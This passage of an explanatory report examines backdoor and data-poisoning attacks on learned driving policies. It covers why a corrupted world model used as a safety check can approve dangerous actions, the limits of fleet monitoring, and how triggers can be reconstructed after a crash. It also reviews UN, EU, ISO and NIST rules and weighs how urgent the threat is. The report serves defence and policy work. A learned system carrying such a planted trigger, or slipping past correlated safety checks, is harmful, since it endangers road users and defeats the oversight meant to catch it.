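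The layer also has to be independent of whatever trained the policy. A developer might use a world model as the safety check, to predict the result of each planned path before the car takes it. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues warn that a corrupted world model can then confidently pass a dangerous action as safe. If the model erases a delivery rider from its predictions during training, it will probably do the same during the check. Liu and colleagues also point out that a series of steps can each look safe and still lead to a dangerous position, so a check that predicts only a moment ahead can approve every step of a path that ends in a crash.

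The ring-road, motorway and MetaDrive experiments all let the policy control the car directly, so they don't show how many of these backdoors a production safety layer would stop. A test of this is probably the most useful missing experiment for anyone writing a safety case.

### Watching the fleet after release

Monitoring also covers all five entry points, but it can detect an attack only after the trigger has appeared, and by then a car may have crashed. Every car in a fleet usually runs the same policy, so an attacker could cause several crashes before the operator understands the first. Detectors that run in the car might shorten the delay, but they would also raise false alarms.

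Whether investigators can find the trigger after a crash depends on what the car recorded. A log of its own speed and steering would show only an unexplained acceleration. If the car also records the movements of nearby vehicles for about the previous ten seconds, investigators can replay the scene in a simulator and change one vehicle's path at a time until the policy no longer accelerates. A single recorded crash would give them a known example of the trigger, which was not available during testing.

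Operators often reuse fleet recordings for training, which risks including the results of an attack. Liu and colleagues describe a stage in a backdoor's lifecycle in which the system stores such results as legitimate experience. A policy that copies recorded driving might learn to repeat the planted action from a recorded crash, whereas an RL policy with a correct reward would learn to avoid it. In both cases, withdrawing the backdoored version fixes the problem only temporarily if the operator trains the next version from the same poisoned source.

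### What rules and standards ask for

The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that apply it, an authority must check a manufacturer's security processes before approving a new vehicle type. Those processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards. The manufacturer must manage risks from suppliers, continually monitor vehicles on the road, keep data for investigating attacks and report at least once a year.

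The regulation's list of threats includes hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack" and software manipulated before an otherwise sound update. Both descriptions could fit a poisoned policy. But the list doesn't mention training data, simulators or learned traffic agents, and its only remedy for compromised parts is good practice in software and hardware development. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask about poisoning, though nothing in the text prompts it to.

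A second UN regulation deals with automated driving itself. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but it is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft, numbered 185, counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The earliest it can be adopted is therefore the end of January 2027.

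The draft UN regulation is built around a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must support this with simulation, track tests and road tests, and report serious events after release. A parallel global technical regulation (GTR) has much the same content but leaves each country to decide whether to adopt it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked for public comments on the GTR in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Neither the law firm's summary nor NHTSA's outline lists training data or learned traffic agents among the requirements.

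The rules that mention simulators treat them as test equipment. A proposed amendment from June would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets criteria for judging results from virtual tests of fully automated vehicles. Both address whether a simulator predicts how the car will behave on a real road. A manufacturer could meet them with an accurate test simulator even if it trained the policy in a different simulator that someone had tampered with.

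Incident reporting has a similar gap. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* covers any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, one of the small computers that run a car's functions. But a control unit running a poisoned policy may be working correctly, executing the approved software exactly as the manufacturer installed it.

Regulators have begun to look at training. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a UN working group's April draft that covers risks in model training and data management, and notes that existing provisions may need evaluation. Another UN document it lists takes the position that regulated safety systems don't learn continuously on the road. Each retrained system counts as a new version that the manufacturer must validate and assess again. If authorities enforce this, a corrupted car in a federated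 scheme couldn't quickly change the policy in other cars, although a well-hidden backdoor could still pass the new tests.

The working group on automated driving expects at least two rounds of amendments to the text, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and requires a car to stop itself safely in certain failures. A backdoored policy wouldn't necessarily trigger that stop, because it can drive into danger without any component reporting a fault.

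Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps:

- ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, describes how to analyse threats and divide security work between a manufacturer and its suppliers. Regulation 155 cites it as an example of what approval staff should know. It also asks companies to manage tools that could affect security, which could include a simulator, but it has no provisions specific to machine learning.
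- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with AI safety in road vehicles and covers training data in some depth. Its published scope concentrates on AI inside the vehicle and excludes specific guidance for software tools that use AI, so a world model or a learned traffic agent used only in training would largely fall outside it.
- UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, includes data integrity and the qualification of tools. This makes it a natural place for evidence about logs and simulators, though its published scope doesn't mention learned traffic agents.
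- NIST AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from 2025, names and classifies poisoned training data, poisoned models and backdoors. It provides a vocabulary for a threat model and sets no requirements.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest legal wording on training-time attacks. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against the manipulation of training data and pre-trained components in high-risk AI systems. Pre-trained components would plausibly include a downloaded world model. But Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so those rules may eventually require measures against poisoning.

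### How urgent is the problem?

As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have poisoned the driving policy of a deployed vehicle. This is only modestly reassuring, because a backdoor leaves no public trace until it is used, and even then a crash could pass for an ordinary software fault, particularly if it looked like the automated car's mistake.

Attackers have compromised the kind of software that developers train with. Vyas and colleagues cite a malicious package that exploited the way a Python installer chooses between packages of the same name, and a weakness that let attackers take over renamed accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also cite a 2024 backdoor in general-purpose software that let attackers run code remotely. None of these incidents involved a driving policy, but they show that a developer can install hostile code through a normal update, which many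 people would consider the least realistic step of the attack.

Another reason to act soon is that an attacker needs little money or time to rehearse in a free simulator. A poisoned dataset can stay on a public website for years and reach several companies. Once a poisoned policy is in a fleet, the attacker can repeat the attack on any car in it.

After a successful test, an attacker must still get the poisoned data into a production pipeline, where it will be mixed with far more clean data than in the experiments. If the poisoning survives that, the trigger must work through real sensors and the behavior it causes must get past the safety layer. Somebody must also drive close to the car and perform the trigger in view of its cameras. A criminal who wants an insurance payout has easier options, so the attack is probably most worthwhile for a well-funded attacker who wants to damage a whole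 fleet or a company's reputation.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the layers fail independently. Three checks that each catch 90% of backdoors would let through 1 in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 10 if they all missed the same ones. A company that uses the same world model to train its policy, test it and screen its actions is closer to 1 in 10. Company descriptions of layered safety rarely give enough detail to tell how much the layers' failures overlap.

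For a large robotaxi firm that trains its own policy and has an independent safety layer, poisoning looks like a smaller risk today than ordinary errors in perception and prediction. The risk is greater for a small developer that downloads its logs, simulated traffic and starting model, and has little besides test mileage as evidence of safety. Training a second policy from separate sources may be too expensive for such a company. Recording hashes and keeping copies of every input costs little, but the company has to do it during training, because it can't reconstruct later what an online traffic service returned.
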